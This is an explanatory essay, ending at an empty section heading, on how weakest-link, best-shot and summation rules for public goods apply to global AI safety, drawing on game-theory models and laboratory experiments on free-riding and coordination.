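# Which parts of global AI safety are weakest-link problems and which are best-shot

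## What are weakest-link and best-shot public goods?

Weakest-link and best-shot public goods are shared benefits that differ in how separate efforts combine to produce them. The smallest effort anyone makes determines how much of a weakest-link good everyone gets, while the largest effort determines how much of a best-shot good everyone gets. The distinction dates from 1983, and economists have since applied it to disease control, defence and the environment. A few writers on artificial intelligence have borrowed it because much of what is called AI safety benefits people who did nothing to produce it, and because it matters for policy whether the most careful company or the least careful one determines how safe everyone is.

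In economics, a public good has two properties. Nobody can shut others out of its benefits, and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. *Why Cooperate?*, Whiteside's (2009) review of the book of the same name, gives the classic example of a lighthouse, whose light reaches every passing ship, including those whose owners paid nothing towards it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, lists international examples of goods that lack one or both properties: a cross-border oil reserve has neither (a private good), a satellite network can serve one more user at no loss to the rest but can lock users out (a club good), and ocean fish stocks are open to all but shrink with use (a common good). A stable climate and the eradication of a disease have both properties.

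Public goods invite free-riding, which means enjoying a good while leaving others to provide it. Within a country, the state can overcome this by taxing or conscripting people. Scott Barrett, the economist whose book Whiteside reviewed, points out in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that no institution has such powers over states. A treaty binds only the countries that join it, and a country that stays out still benefits from, for example, cleaner air. How serious the problem is for a particular good depends largely on how countries' contributions combine.

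### Efforts need not add up

Economists used to assume that contributions to a public good add up: if three towns pay for 1, 5 and 9 units of flood defence, the region has 15. In 1983 the American economist Jack Hirshleifer observed that contributions can also combine in other ways. He called the rule that turns separate efforts into a shared amount the "social composition function". Later writers, including Sandler (2006), call it the "aggregation technology".

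Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* retells Hirshleifer's illustration of the weakest-link rule, a low-lying island called Anarchia. Each resident builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. When the sea rises above the lowest dyke, it floods the whole island, so any extra height on the other dykes is wasted. Hirshleifer illustrated the opposite case, the best-shot rule, with a ring of anti-missile batteries defending a city against a single nuclear missile. One hit saves the city, and additional hits or misses change nothing, so the city's safety depends only on the best shot.

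Write x₁, x₂ and so on for the efforts of the separate actors, and Q for the amount of the good that all of them enjoy. The three basic rules are then:

- Weakest-link: Q = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- Summation: Q = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Best-shot: Q = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Other weakest-link examples in the literature include a convoy that sails at the speed of its slowest ship and an orchestra that one bad player can spoil. The actors can also be parts of a single organisation. Kovenock and Roberson quote the IRA's statement after it failed to kill a target, "We only have to be lucky once". A government that counts success as stopping every attack faces a weakest-link problem across its own buildings and officials.

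Brooks objects that a nervous resident in the island story could build a dyke around their own land, and the same objection applies to many supposed weakest-link problems. Suppose the island is a square that two residents split down the middle. Each has a coastline equal to two sides of the square, and the dividing line adds a third. The nervous resident can therefore pay for three sides of dyke instead of the two they would build under the shared scheme, and stay dry whatever the neighbour does. The neighbour gets the inner wall free, and together they build five sides of dyke where a joint project would need four. The weakest-link rule still applies to protecting the whole island, but not to protecting one plot if its owner can afford the extra wall. A weakest-link claim therefore depends on the often unstated assumption that the careful have no affordable way to protect themselves from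 the careless.

### The cases in between

Most real cases probably lie somewhere between the extremes. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, use a family of formulas that joins all three rules. If every actor counts equally, and we scale the result so that identical efforts of 5 yield a Q of 5, the family is:

Q = (average of x^r)^(1/r)

The formula raises each effort to the power r, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/r. The value of r determines how much weight low efforts get relative to high ones. As r approaches minus infinity, Q approaches the smallest effort, and as r approaches plus infinity, Q approaches the largest. At r = 1, Q is the average effort, which for a fixed group is the summation case divided by the number of actors.

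If three actors put in efforts of 1, 5 and 9 and r = -1, the efforts raised to the power r are 1, 0.2 and about 0.11. Their average is about 0.44, and its reciprocal gives a Q of about 2.3. With r = 2, the squares are 1, 25 and 81, their average is about 35.7, and its square root gives a Q of about 6.0. The table also shows how much Q rises if one of the three actors puts in one more unit of effort, which is more useful than Q itself.

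| Rule | r | Q | Gain if the lowest adds 1 | Gain if the middle adds 1 | Gain if the highest adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | minus infinity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weaker-link | -1 | 2.3 | 1.41 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Summation (as an average) | 1 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Better-shot | 2 | 6.0 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Best-shot | plus infinity | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under the standard definition of the table's two softer rules, a good is weaker-link if smaller contributions have the greater marginal effect on the total, and better-shot if larger ones do (Arce and Sandler 2001). In the formula, r is below 1 for weaker-link goods and above 1 for better-shot goods. Every actor's effort counts under both rules, but some actors' effort can count far more than others'. At r = -1, an extra unit from the least careful actor does about seventy times as much good as one from the most careful.

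Within the weaker-link range, the effect of one actor doing nothing depends on r. If r is negative, Q drops to zero, just as under the strict weakest-link rule. If r is between 0 and 1, the others' efforts still count. For example, efforts of 0, 5 and 9 with r = 0.5 give a Q of about 3.0. So two people could agree that a problem is "weaker-link" but disagree about whether a single actor who does nothing reduces Q to zero.

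Cornes and Hartley's full version also gives each actor its own weight, which matters wherever actors differ in size. Under summation with unequal weights, a large actor's effort can change the total far more than a small actor's. Because the small actors' efforts still add to the total, this is not a best-shot problem, though it can look like one.

### Barrett's five types

Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) turns these rules into a guide for diplomacy and sorts global public goods into five types. Barrett calls best-shot "single best effort" and summation "aggregate effort". The table follows the version reproduced by AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, with one example for each type.

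| Type | Supply depends on | Example | Institutions that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best single effort, by one country or a group | Defence against asteroids | Treaties in some cases, bodies such as the UN in others |
| Weakest link | The weakest individual effort | Eradicating a disease | Consensus in the World Health Assembly, Security Council resolutions, customary law |
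| Aggregate effort | The total effort of all countries | Limiting climate change | Treaties |
| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Not using nuclear weapons | Treaties, norms, customary law |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time | Non-binding resolutions, sometimes treaties |

The last column follows from the second. A climate treaty can still cut emissions if some countries refuse to join, so a treaty suits an aggregate-effort good. An eradication campaign fails if even one country refuses to join, because the disease survives there and can spread again. Barrett warns in a chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods that an ordinary treaty may be the wrong tool for such a good, since countries have to opt in. Under the World Health Organization's constitution, by contrast, health regulations that its assembly adopts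 bind every member that doesn't explicitly reject them. Coordination goods need the least enforcement. A pilot who wants to land safely already has a reason to speak a language that the control tower understands, and Barrett expects no trouble with enforcement once enough countries have adopted a standard.

In another review of the book, also titled *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly (2009) places the first three types on a spectrum by how many states have to cooperate. One state is enough to deflect an asteroid. Slowing climate change takes most of the large emitters but can do without Monaco and Montenegro, and ending polio takes every state.

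Mutual restraint and coordination don't fit on that spectrum because they describe what countries do, not how those actions combine. Barrett's 2006 chapter uses the ozone layer as its example of mutual restraint, since countries protect it by not releasing certain chemicals. The same passage calls it a summation good, since the harm depends on the total released. Both labels are right, so calling something a mutual restraint problem classifies it only partly. A full classification also says whether a single violator undoes everyone else's restraint or only subtracts from it.

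Anomaly also objects that Barrett stretches the idea of a public good too far, for instance by counting the protection of human rights as one because people everywhere are distressed when others suffer abuse. If the distress were the harm, Anomaly replies, then covering up a massacre would supply the good just as well as preventing the massacre, and more cheaply. The framework works best for outcomes that nearly everyone would recognise as a benefit, whatever their moral views. Avoiding a pandemic engineered with the help of an AI model clearly qualifies, but some other things that people classify as AI safety are less clear cases.

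### Two attempts to sort AI safety

AI Impacts applied Barrett's scheme to AI in an August 2016 article about a future in which governments lead the development of systems far more capable than humans. It classed the technical problem of giving such a system the right values and keeping it under control as single best effort, like asteroid defence. It argued that, without a race, some country would probably make a serious attempt to solve this problem on its own. It classed two other problems as mutual restraint. The first country to build such a system would be tempted to keep the benefits for itself, and fear of this would set off a race. AI Impacts suggested the taboo on using nuclear weapons, which has held since 1945, as a model for restraint, and a treaty among the few capable countries might help a similar taboo form.

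The technical classification takes up one paragraph and applies only "in isolation", an important qualification because the rest of the article is about a race. The claim about sharing the benefits is open to Anomaly's objection. A country that is about to win would lose by holding back, so it's doubtful that this kind of restraint is good for everyone, at least once it is clear who is ahead. Governments have also not taken the lead so far. Most frontier developers, the organisations that train AI models at or near the highest existing capability, are private companies, and Barrett's scheme was not designed to describe their incentives.

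Blomquist and colleagues made the second attempt in March 2025, using three of the five types. They classify the joint development of standards for assessing safety as aggregate effort. Their weakest-link good is basic safety capacity and monitoring in every jurisdiction where anyone develops or deploys AI, which they liken to disease surveillance. Their best-shot goods are breakthroughs in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified) and in robustness techniques, which keep a system reliable under unusual or hostile inputs.

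The report gives this classification only three sentences per type in more than forty pages, and doesn't test it against any evidence. Parts of it also seem inconsistent with the report's own reasoning. One reason the report gives for wanting broad participation in standards is that developers might move to wherever the rules are loosest. That is a concern about the lowest standard, not the total, and Barrett's own table classifies standards as a coordination problem. The best-shot entry is stronger, and it agrees with AI Impacts. But Blomquist and colleagues add that the solutions must then reach everyone, which is a different task from discovering them.

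Elsewhere they distinguish between the knowledge that safety research produces and the inputs to that research, a distinction that helps more than the three labels do. The knowledge often behaves like a public good, but inputs such as skilled staff and compute do not. (Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models.) While one laboratory is using a chip, another can't use it.

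### How to classify a task

Polio shows why a single label rarely fits a whole field. Barrett classes the knowledge of how to make a polio vaccine, which came from the most successful laboratories, as a best-shot good. An American charity paid for the research that led to Jonas Salk's and Albert Sabin's vaccines, which countries all over the world now use. Ending the disease with those vaccines is a weakest-link good, because it now depends on the countries where the virus still circulates.

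A classification therefore has to start by naming the good, the actors whose efforts produce it, and the stage of the work. The next step is to work out whose extra effort would change the outcome, which the table of gains shows for the made-up numbers. If only the least careful actor's would, the stage is weakest-link. If only the leader's would, it is best-shot, and if a unit of effort does the same good whoever supplies it, the stage follows summation. As Brooks's dyke shows, any weakest-link answer also needs a check on whether the careful actors can wall themselves off, and what that would take.

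Each of the three can change the answer. Take the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. Inside one company, the relevant actors are the teams and systems that guard the weights. A thief needs only one way in, so the company's defences look close to weakest-link. Across companies, the answer also depends on whether a thief who fails at one developer can steal an equally useful model from another. Strong security at the first developer helps only if the second developer's model is less useful or better guarded.

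## Who free-rides under each rule, and how much safety results?

People whose extra effort would improve safety may have no reason to make it. Varian studied this problem in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, using teams of programmers and system administrators whose separate efforts determine whether a shared computer system works. His model is simple enough to solve by hand, and it applies to any group that shares a risk, such as two AI developers who would both suffer if either had a serious accident.

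Each actor i chooses an effort xᵢ and pays cᵢ for each unit of it. The aggregation technology turns the efforts into the shared amount Q. The system works with probability P(Q), which rises with Q, but by less and less. If actor i values a working system at vᵢ, its expected payoff is:

vᵢ × P(Q) − cᵢ × xᵢ

Suppose there are two actors, H and L, who place a high value of 10 and a low value of 2 on success. Each unit of effort costs either actor 1, and the chance of success is P(Q) = 1 − e^(−Q). With no effort, failure is certain. One unit of Q raises the chance of success to 63%, and a second raises it to 86%.

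An actor whose effort raises Q one for one adds effort until its marginal benefit equals its marginal cost, vᵢ × P′(Q) = cᵢ. In the example P′(Q) is e^(−Q), so the actor wants Q to equal ln(vᵢ/cᵢ), which is 2.30 for H and 0.69 for L. This is the actor's stand-alone level, the amount it would supply under summation or best-shot if nobody else did anything, or under weakest-link if everyone else matched it. The remaining chance of failure at that level is cᵢ/vᵢ, which is 10% for H and 50% for L.

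What the actors actually do depends on how they respond to each other. The outcomes to look for are Nash equilibria, in which no actor gains by changing only its own choice.

### If efforts add up

Under summation, each actor tops up the other's effort until the total reaches its own stand-alone level, and supplies nothing if the total is already that high. Suppose L starts with 0.69 and H adds 1.61, for a total of 2.30. L now has far more safety than it would supply alone, so it cuts back and H makes up the difference. This continues until H supplies all 2.30 and L supplies nothing, which gives a 90% chance of success. In Varian's model, whatever the values and costs, the actor with the highest ratio of benefit to cost supplies all the effort and the rest free-ride.

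Olson (2008), in *collective action*, calls this pattern the "exploitation of the great by the small", and finds milder versions of it in military alliances, international organisations and cartels. Olson's 1965 book introduced the term "privileged group" for a group in which some member gains enough to supply the good alone. H makes this pair a privileged group. Twenty actors who each valued success at 0.9 would not be one. Their combined value of 18 would justify enough effort for a 94% chance of success, but each unit of effort costs 1 and would be worth at most 0.9 to any one of them, so they would supply none.

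Free-riding does little damage in the two-actor example. The combined payoff of H and L is highest at a total effort of 2.48, where the chance of success is 92%. H stops at 2.30 because it ignores the 2 that L would gain from success, but this lowers the chance of success by only two percentage points. The arrangement is therefore close to efficient, though it may be unfair to H.

The loss can be bigger when the actor who cares most doesn't have the lowest costs. If H's effort cost 2 a unit, H would still do all the work, because its benefit-cost ratio of 5 is higher than L's ratio of 2. Success would fall to 80%, and the work would cost H twice what it would have cost L.

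The order of moves matters too, because whoever goes first can commit to doing nothing. In the original example, H would still contribute if it went first, because relying on L would give it a 50% chance of success, worth 5, while supplying 2.30 units itself would net it 6.70. But if L's value were 3.1 instead of 2, H would do slightly better by supplying nothing and leaving the work to L, and the chance of success would drop from 90% to 68%. Varian concludes that the actor with the lower benefit-cost ratio should move first if the goal is the most reliable system.

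### If the lowest effort decides

Under the weakest-link rule, each actor does best by matching the other's effort, up to its own stand-alone level. L won't supply more than 0.69, so anything H supplied beyond that would be wasted. If they settle on the highest effort both will accept, each supplies 0.69 and the chance of success is 50%. It would still be 50% if H valued success at 1,000, so one very committed actor can't make up for the other's low effort as it can with a summation good.

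At the joint optimum, each actor contributes 1.79 units of effort and the probability of success is 83%. This is lower than the 92% under summation because raising Q by one unit now takes a unit of effort from each actor. Varian shows that the optimum is always lower for this reason. The table compares the outcomes, assuming that H does all the work at the summation optimum.

| Outcome | H's effort | L's effort | Success | H's payoff | L's payoff |
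|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation, equilibrium | 2.30 | 0 | 90% | 6.70 | 1.80 |
| Summation, joint optimum | 2.48 | 0 | 92% | 6.68 | 1.83 |
| Weakest-link, best equilibrium | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% | 4.31 | 0.31 |
| Weakest-link, joint optimum | 1.79 | 1.79 | 83% | 6.54 | −0.13 |

Nobody free-rides in the weakest-link equilibrium, since L pays exactly as much as H. Yet the shortfall is 33 points, against 2 under summation. It arises because L takes no account of how much H would gain from a higher minimum. L would also refuse to move to the joint optimum, where its payoff is worse than if neither actor did anything. H would gain about 2.2 from the move and L would lose about 0.4, so H could compensate L and still come out ahead. (Varian also looks at whether fines and liability rules could close such gaps.)

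This seems to contradict the article that started the literature, Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), which found that underprovision tends to be milder under the weakest-link rule than under summation. Hirshleifer used this finding to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when the community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

The two results are compatible because the rule with the larger shortfall depends on how similar the actors are. If H and L both valued success at 10, the best weakest-link equilibrium would have each supplying 2.30, which is also the joint optimum. Under summation they would reach 90%, while the joint optimum is 95%. With H's value fixed at 10, summation has the larger shortfall when L's value is above about 6.2, and weakest-link has the larger one when it is below. Hirshleifer's reassuring result therefore applies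 to groups whose members have similar stakes and costs, and it would be risky to assume either similarity among the world's AI developers.

If L's value fell to 1, its stand-alone level would be zero, and so would the chance of success, whatever H did. Brooks describes the same failure in the island story, where a resident with no interest in dykes leaves the whole coast undefended. Now suppose L's value is 2 again and H can protect itself alone at 1.5 a unit, the same ratio as three sides of dyke to two. H would then buy enough for an 85% chance of its own safety and get a payoff of 5.65, compared with 4.31 from the shared scheme. Self-protection remains worthwhile for H until a unit of it costs about 2.3 times as much as a unit of shared effort.

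### Which weakest-link equilibrium?

The 50% figure assumes that both actors choose 0.69, but any matching pair of efforts from zero to 0.69 is also an equilibrium. If each expects the other to supply 0.4, supplying more achieves nothing, and an actor that supplies less loses more from the drop in safety than it gains by reducing its effort. Cornes and Hartley prove that for any number of actors the range runs from zero to the lowest stand-alone level in the group.

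It is reasonable to expect the top of that range, since both actors prefer it. H gets 4.31 and L gets 0.31 there, compared with 2.90 and 0.26 at 0.4 each. Varian considers the highest equilibrium the natural one to expect for this reason. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), a short correction to a diagram in the original article, also puts the outcome at the upper limit.

The case is much stronger when the actors move in turn. Whoever goes first can choose 0.69 knowing that the other will see it and match it, so only the highest equilibrium remains. *An experimental evaluation of weakest link/best shot models of public goods* (1989), a laboratory study, reports that sequential play strongly confirmed the theory under all three rules.

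When actors move at the same time, each has to trust the other to aim high, and Cornes and Hartley note that experiments have given only qualified support to the prediction that they will. They also have a theoretical reason for doubt, which comes from the softer, weaker-link rules. When r is below 1 in their formula, there is generally just one equilibrium with positive effort. They show that as r falls towards minus infinity, and the rule approaches strict weakest-link, this equilibrium need not approach the best weakest-link equilibrium.

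Suppose H and L both value success at 10 and the rule is almost, but not exactly, weakest-link. When their efforts are equal, an actor who trims its effort slightly saves the full cost of what it trims, while Q falls by only about half as much. At 2.30 each, trimming is worthwhile for both actors, and they stop only when each is down to 1.61, which lowers success from 90% to 80%. With five such actors, each supplies 0.69 and success is 50%. So softening the rule slightly brings free-riding back, and the problem gets worse as the group grows. Most real weakest-link problems are probably a bit soft, so the efficient result for similar actors looks fragile.

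### If the highest effort decides

Varian treats best-shot as equivalent to summation, arguing that only the actor with the highest benefit-cost ratio will contribute. This is correct for the original example. If H waited for L to pay, it would get a 50% chance of success, worth 5, but it can get 6.70 by paying for 2.30 units itself. H therefore pays and L free-rides, as under summation.

But the equivalence fails when the actors are more alike. If L's value rises to 9, its stand-alone level becomes 2.20. When L supplies that much, the chance of success is 89%, and H gets a payoff of 8.89 without any effort. H would get only 6.70 by replacing L's effort with its own 2.30, so H waits. L prefers supplying the effort, for a payoff of 5.80, to certain failure. This is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse case, in which H supplies the effort and L waits.

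Summation has only one equilibrium for the same pair because H can add 0.11 to L's 2.20. L then cuts back, H adds more, and this continues until H supplies all the effort. Under best-shot, effort that falls short of the other actor's achieves nothing, so H would have to supply the full 2.30 to improve on L's 2.20. The second equilibrium under best-shot appears once L's value passes about 3.0.

Cornes and Hartley show that, in general, the best-shot rule has one equilibrium for each actor whose stand-alone level is high enough that everyone else would rather wait than replace it. In their example, two people have the same tastes but different incomes, and either may be the one who contributes unless one is more than twice as rich as the other. They also solve a softer version, better-shot, and find that once r is large enough, its equilibria are exactly the best-shot ones, with a single contributor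 in each.

A privileged group can therefore still have a problem when several of its members would each pay for the good alone, because the model doesn't determine which of them pays. Two well-funded laboratories could each leave an expensive piece of safety research to the other. If both wait, nobody supplies it, and if both pay, the smaller effort is redundant. Deciding in turn resolves this, but it favours the laboratory that goes first, which can decline to pay and leave the research to the other.

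Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008) conclude in *Secure or Insure?* that a best-shot security game has no equilibrium in which anyone protects the system. They argue that once one player protects it, all the others stop, and once all have stopped, everyone wants to start again. That follows only if all the players have to act alike. If protection costs less than both the expected loss and insurance against it, which the game also allows, then one player protecting fully while the others do nothing is an equilibrium, because the protector would lose by stopping and nobody else would gain by starting. Their broader point, that best-shot groups benefit a great deal from having someone to coordinate them, doesn't depend on this mistake.

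The chance of success can also depend heavily on which actor contributes. When L's value is 3.1, success is 90% if H contributes and 68% if L does, while the joint optimum is 92%. Hirshleifer wrote in 1983 that underprovision tends to be worse under best-shot than under summation, and this is one way that can happen.

### What more actors do

Under the summation rule, adding identical actors doesn't change total effort in equilibrium, but it raises the total that would be best for the group. If each actor values success at 10, the chance of failure stays at 10% however many there are, although ten actors would do best as a group to reduce it to 1%. Under the weakest-link rule, the best equilibrium matches the group optimum at any group size, because each new actor raises the total cost and total benefit of a higher minimum in the same proportion.

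Actors who differ change this picture. Under summation the cheapest supplier determines the outcome, and a larger group is more likely to include a very cheap one. Under weakest-link the most expensive supplier determines it, and a larger group is more likely to include a very expensive one. Varian concludes that reliability rises with numbers in the first case and falls in the second. For a sense of scale, suppose each actor values success at 10 and has a unit cost drawn at random from between 1 and 5. The average chances of success are then:

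| Number of actors | Summation, equilibrium | Summation, optimum | Weakest-link, best equilibrium | Weakest-link, optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 93% | 60% | 70% |
| 19 | 88% | 99% | 52% | 70% |

If some part of AI safety is weakest-link, then in this model a new developer can lower the highest equilibrium level of safety but can't raise it. The reverse is true when safety depends on the sum of all developers' efforts, where a new developer can raise the equilibrium level but can't lower it. Some people who disagree about whether more frontier developers would make the world safer may therefore be disagreeing about how developers' efforts combine to produce safety.

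Large weakest-link groups are also more fragile, since each member's effort is worthwhile only if every other member contributes. If each member has an independent 1% chance of doing nothing, the chance that at least one does nothing is 5% in a group of five and 63% in a group of a hundred. Grossklags and colleagues argue that in a large group even a faint rumour of one defector could make the rest give up.

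Insurance in their game, such as keeping backups, reduces a player's own losses without helping anyone else. If the expected loss is 10, full protection costs 4, and full insurance costs 6, then shared protection is better than insurance only while the lowest protection level in the group stays above two-thirds of the maximum. Once players expect someone to fall below that level, even if that player still provides some protection, they all switch to insurance and shared protection drops to zero.

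### What the model leaves out

Varian assumes that everyone knows everyone else's costs. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg study the weakest-link case when each participant knows only its own cost. They still find several equilibria, even among participants who are alike before they learn their costs, and even the best equilibrium is inefficient. This weakens the most optimistic weakest-link result, since an actor who can't tell how little the others will do has a reason to do less. Outsiders would probably struggle to work out what a safety measure costs an AI developer, particularly if the main cost is delay.

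The model also leaves out rivalry, since H's effort affects L only through safety. AI developers compete for customers and staff, and one that cuts its safety effort may get a product out sooner. Suppose that under the weakest-link rule, each unit by which L's effort falls below H's also wins L business worth 0.5. The highest effort L would match then falls from 0.69 to 0.29, and the chance of success falls from 50% to 25%. If the business were worth 1 per unit, L would undercut any positive effort, and the only equilibrium would be zero effort from both. A fairly modest commercial advantage could therefore reduce safety more than any free-riding in the original example.

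Every actor in the basic model wants the system to work. An actor who gains from failure would supply no effort. Under summation or best-shot, this would leave H's 90% unchanged, but under the weakest-link rule it would reduce success to zero unless the others could exclude that actor or protect themselves separately. Someone who actively attacks the system can do harm under any of the rules. Varian models attackers separately, as players whose effort counts against the defender's.

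## Do people in experiments behave as the theory predicts?

In laboratory experiments, economists choose the aggregation technology, pay people according to the result, and test whether they play as the model predicts. People mostly follow the prediction when they take turns under the best-shot rule, or when the same two people play repeatedly under the weakest-link rule. Large groups that can't talk do far worse than the best equilibrium under the weakest-link rule, even when every member has the same stakes.

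### Taking turns

*An experimental evaluation of weakest link/best shot models of public goods*, by Glenn Harrison and Jack Hirshleifer, found that people behaved as the theory predicts when they moved in turn, free-riding least under weakest-link and most under best-shot. When they submitted sealed bids at the same time, groups got only part of the way to the theoretical ideal.

*Is Behavioural Economics doomed?*, a book on experimental tests of economic theory, lists the payoffs of the two-player best-shot game. A contribution of $1.64 gave each player a benefit of $1.95, one of $3.28 gave each $3.70, and one of $4.10 gave each $4.50. A player who pays alone makes the most profit, 42 cents, by contributing $3.28. If the first mover gives nothing, the second mover's best reply is therefore to pay $3.28, and the first mover gets $3.70 for free. If the first mover gives anything, the second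 does best by giving nothing. A selfish first mover should therefore give nothing, and that is more or less what happened.

It's a little surprising that people accept such a lopsided result, because they often reject unequal offers in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split $10 and a rejection leaves both with nothing. Duffy and Feltovich, in *Does observation of others affect learning in strategic environments*, cite an explanation from Prasnikar and Roth, who ran both games in 1992. Proposers in the ultimatum game earn more on average by being fairly generous, because they avoid rejections, while first movers in the best-shot game earn less by being generous and so learn to stop.

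Prasnikar and Roth also varied what players knew. Each person kept the same role for ten games. When players knew that both faced the same payoffs, no first mover contributed anything in the last eight games. When they knew only their own payoffs, one player still usually paid $3.28 while the other paid nothing, but in more than half of those cases the first mover paid. A first mover who pays never finds out that the other player would have paid instead. Two laboratories that don't know how much the other values a piece of research are in a similar position, and the theory is a poor guide to which of them will fund it.

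### The slide to the lowest effort

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the most influential weakest-link experiment. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes the design. In each round, undergraduates at Texas A&M University, in groups of 14 to 16, each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to each other. Each earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. They then learned what the lowest effort had been.

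If everyone chooses 7, each person earns $1.30 a round, and if everyone chooses 1, each earns 70 cents. There are seven equilibria, one for each number that everyone could choose, and all players therefore prefer the one at 7. First choices varied widely, but the groups' choices then fell to the bottom of the range. Some of the same students also played a version in which effort was free, and some played in pairs.

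| Players | Cost of a unit of effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 | 10 cents | 72% reached the lowest effort within 10 rounds |
| 14 to 16 | Nothing | 96% reached the highest effort by round 5 |
| 14 to 16, after the free rounds | 10 cents | 84% reached the lowest effort within 5 rounds |
| 2, same partner throughout | 10 cents | 90% reached the highest effort within 7 rounds |
| 2, new partner each round | 10 cents | No clear trend |

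Nearly everyone chose 7 in the rounds where effort was free, so confusion is unlikely to explain the decline in effort. Even groups in which everyone had aimed high did not keep doing so once effort cost money again.

The payoffs show why a sensible person might give up. Suppose the others will each choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 1 guarantees 70 cents. Choosing 7 pays $1.30 if all the others do the same, but only 10 cents if even one doesn't, so it is the better bet only if the chance that they all choose 7 is above 50%. You therefore need to be 50% confident in a single partner, but 84% confident in each of the others in a group of five, and 95% in a group of fifteen. If you are 90% confident in each, choosing 7 pays an average of $1.18 in a pair and 37 cents in a group of fifteen. The larger group can fail just because its members doubt one another, even if none of them is selfish or careless.

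As with H and L, the absence of free-riding does not mean the group has succeeded. When everyone chooses an effort of 1, they all pay the same amount, but each earns 60 cents less than they could.

A year later van Huyck and colleagues published a version in which the group's middle effort counted instead of the lowest. Groups of nine converged on whatever their middle effort had been in the first round, and effort didn't fall from there. This might suggest that a weakest-link problem gets much easier once a single low effort can't decide the outcome, but it isn't clear how much the change of rule contributed. Devetag and Ortmann (2006) point out in *When and Why*, a survey of these experiments, that this version also punished people much more heavily for straying far from the rest of the group.

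Other researchers have reproduced the slide with groups of 6 to 14 people, but coordination seems to start failing in even smaller groups. According to Gillet and Van Vugt, who study leadership in these games, the prediction of efficient play holds for two players and fairly well for three, but not for larger groups. Di Girolamo (2015) compared groups of three and six over ten rounds and found that the groups of three coordinated more easily. The difference between three frontier AI developers and six could therefore matter a good deal, if their safety efforts do combine by the weakest-link rule.

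### When nobody knows how much is enough

In the games described so far, players know exactly what each level of effort achieves. With many dangers, including those from AI, people don't know how much effort is enough to prevent a disaster. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) tested how this uncertainty affects cooperation under the weakest-link and summation rules, with 580 university students in Vienna.

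The students played in groups of ten. Each had 20 tokens. The first ten cost 10 cents each to give away, and the other ten cost 50 cents each. Each token given returned 5 cents to every member of the group. If the group missed a threshold, every member lost €15. The threshold was a minimum for each person under the weakest-link rule and a total for the group under summation. Some groups knew that the threshold was 15 tokens per person or 150 in total, depending on the rule. Others knew only that it was between 10 and 20 per person, or between 100 and 200 in total, with every value equally likely.

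In theory, uncertainty should do more harm under summation. Once a person has given ten tokens, another costs 50 cents but raises the chance of success by only about one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the giver, plus the 5-cent return. The only equilibrium in which everyone gives the same amount is zero. Under the weakest-link rule, if all ten people are giving 15 tokens, anyone who drops to 14 lowers the chance of success by nine percentage points, at a cost to themselves of about €1.36. Matching the others is still worthwhile, so equilibria with high giving remain.

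The students did the opposite. They played one round in silence, then joined new groups in which each person announced a non-binding pledge before choosing. They got no feedback between the rounds.

| Rule | Threshold | Chance of success, no pledges | Chance of success, with pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | Known | 30% | 90% |
| Weakest-link | Uncertain | 2% | 15% |
| Summation | Known | 30% | 60% |
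| Summation | Uncertain | 37% | 50% |

Even a narrow range of uncertainty, from 14 to 16 tokens each, cut the weakest-link figure with pledges to 46%, compared with 74% for the equivalent summation groups. Each condition had only about ten groups, so the gap between 90% and 60% for known thresholds is a difference of three groups and could easily be chance. The fall from 90% to 15% is much too large to be chance.

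Average contributions hardly changed when the threshold became uncertain, but the weakest-link groups failed because a few members gave very little. With a known threshold and pledges, 99% of students gave at least 15 tokens, while with an uncertain threshold 5% gave nothing. If one person in twenty gives nothing, about 40% of randomly drawn groups of ten will contain at least one such person, and 40% of the groups did have a member who gave too little for the group to have any chance of success. Under summation, other members could partly make up for such people, and a quarter of the students gave all 20 tokens.

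These results partly conflict with earlier and better-known ones. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg ran the summation game in 2012 with climate tipping points in mind. Carlsson and colleagues report that the groups in that experiment avoided the catastrophe 80% of the time when they knew the threshold and 7% of the time when they didn't. In a 2014 follow-up with the narrower range, the success rate was zero. Its participants pledged almost as much as the Vienna students later did, but on average gave only about half of that, while the Vienna students largely kept their pledges.

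One possible reason is that Barrett and Dannenberg let people play five practice rounds, in which they could learn that others broke their promises. Carlsson and colleagues mention this but say they can't settle the question. If it is the reason, the earlier result may be the better guide to long-running relationships, where everyone has a track record.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies the climate experiments to AI developers, who disagree about where unacceptable risk begins. Mengesha treats the collapse of cooperation under uncertainty as established, which is too strong for summation goods now that the Vienna students have behaved differently. The worry is better founded for weakest-link goods, which Barrett and Dannenberg didn't test. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file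 plans for specified emergencies. Those that failed to act on their plans could forfeit a bond. The bond may matter as much as the filing, since similar pledges in the two sets of experiments led to very different results depending on whether people kept them.

### What helps

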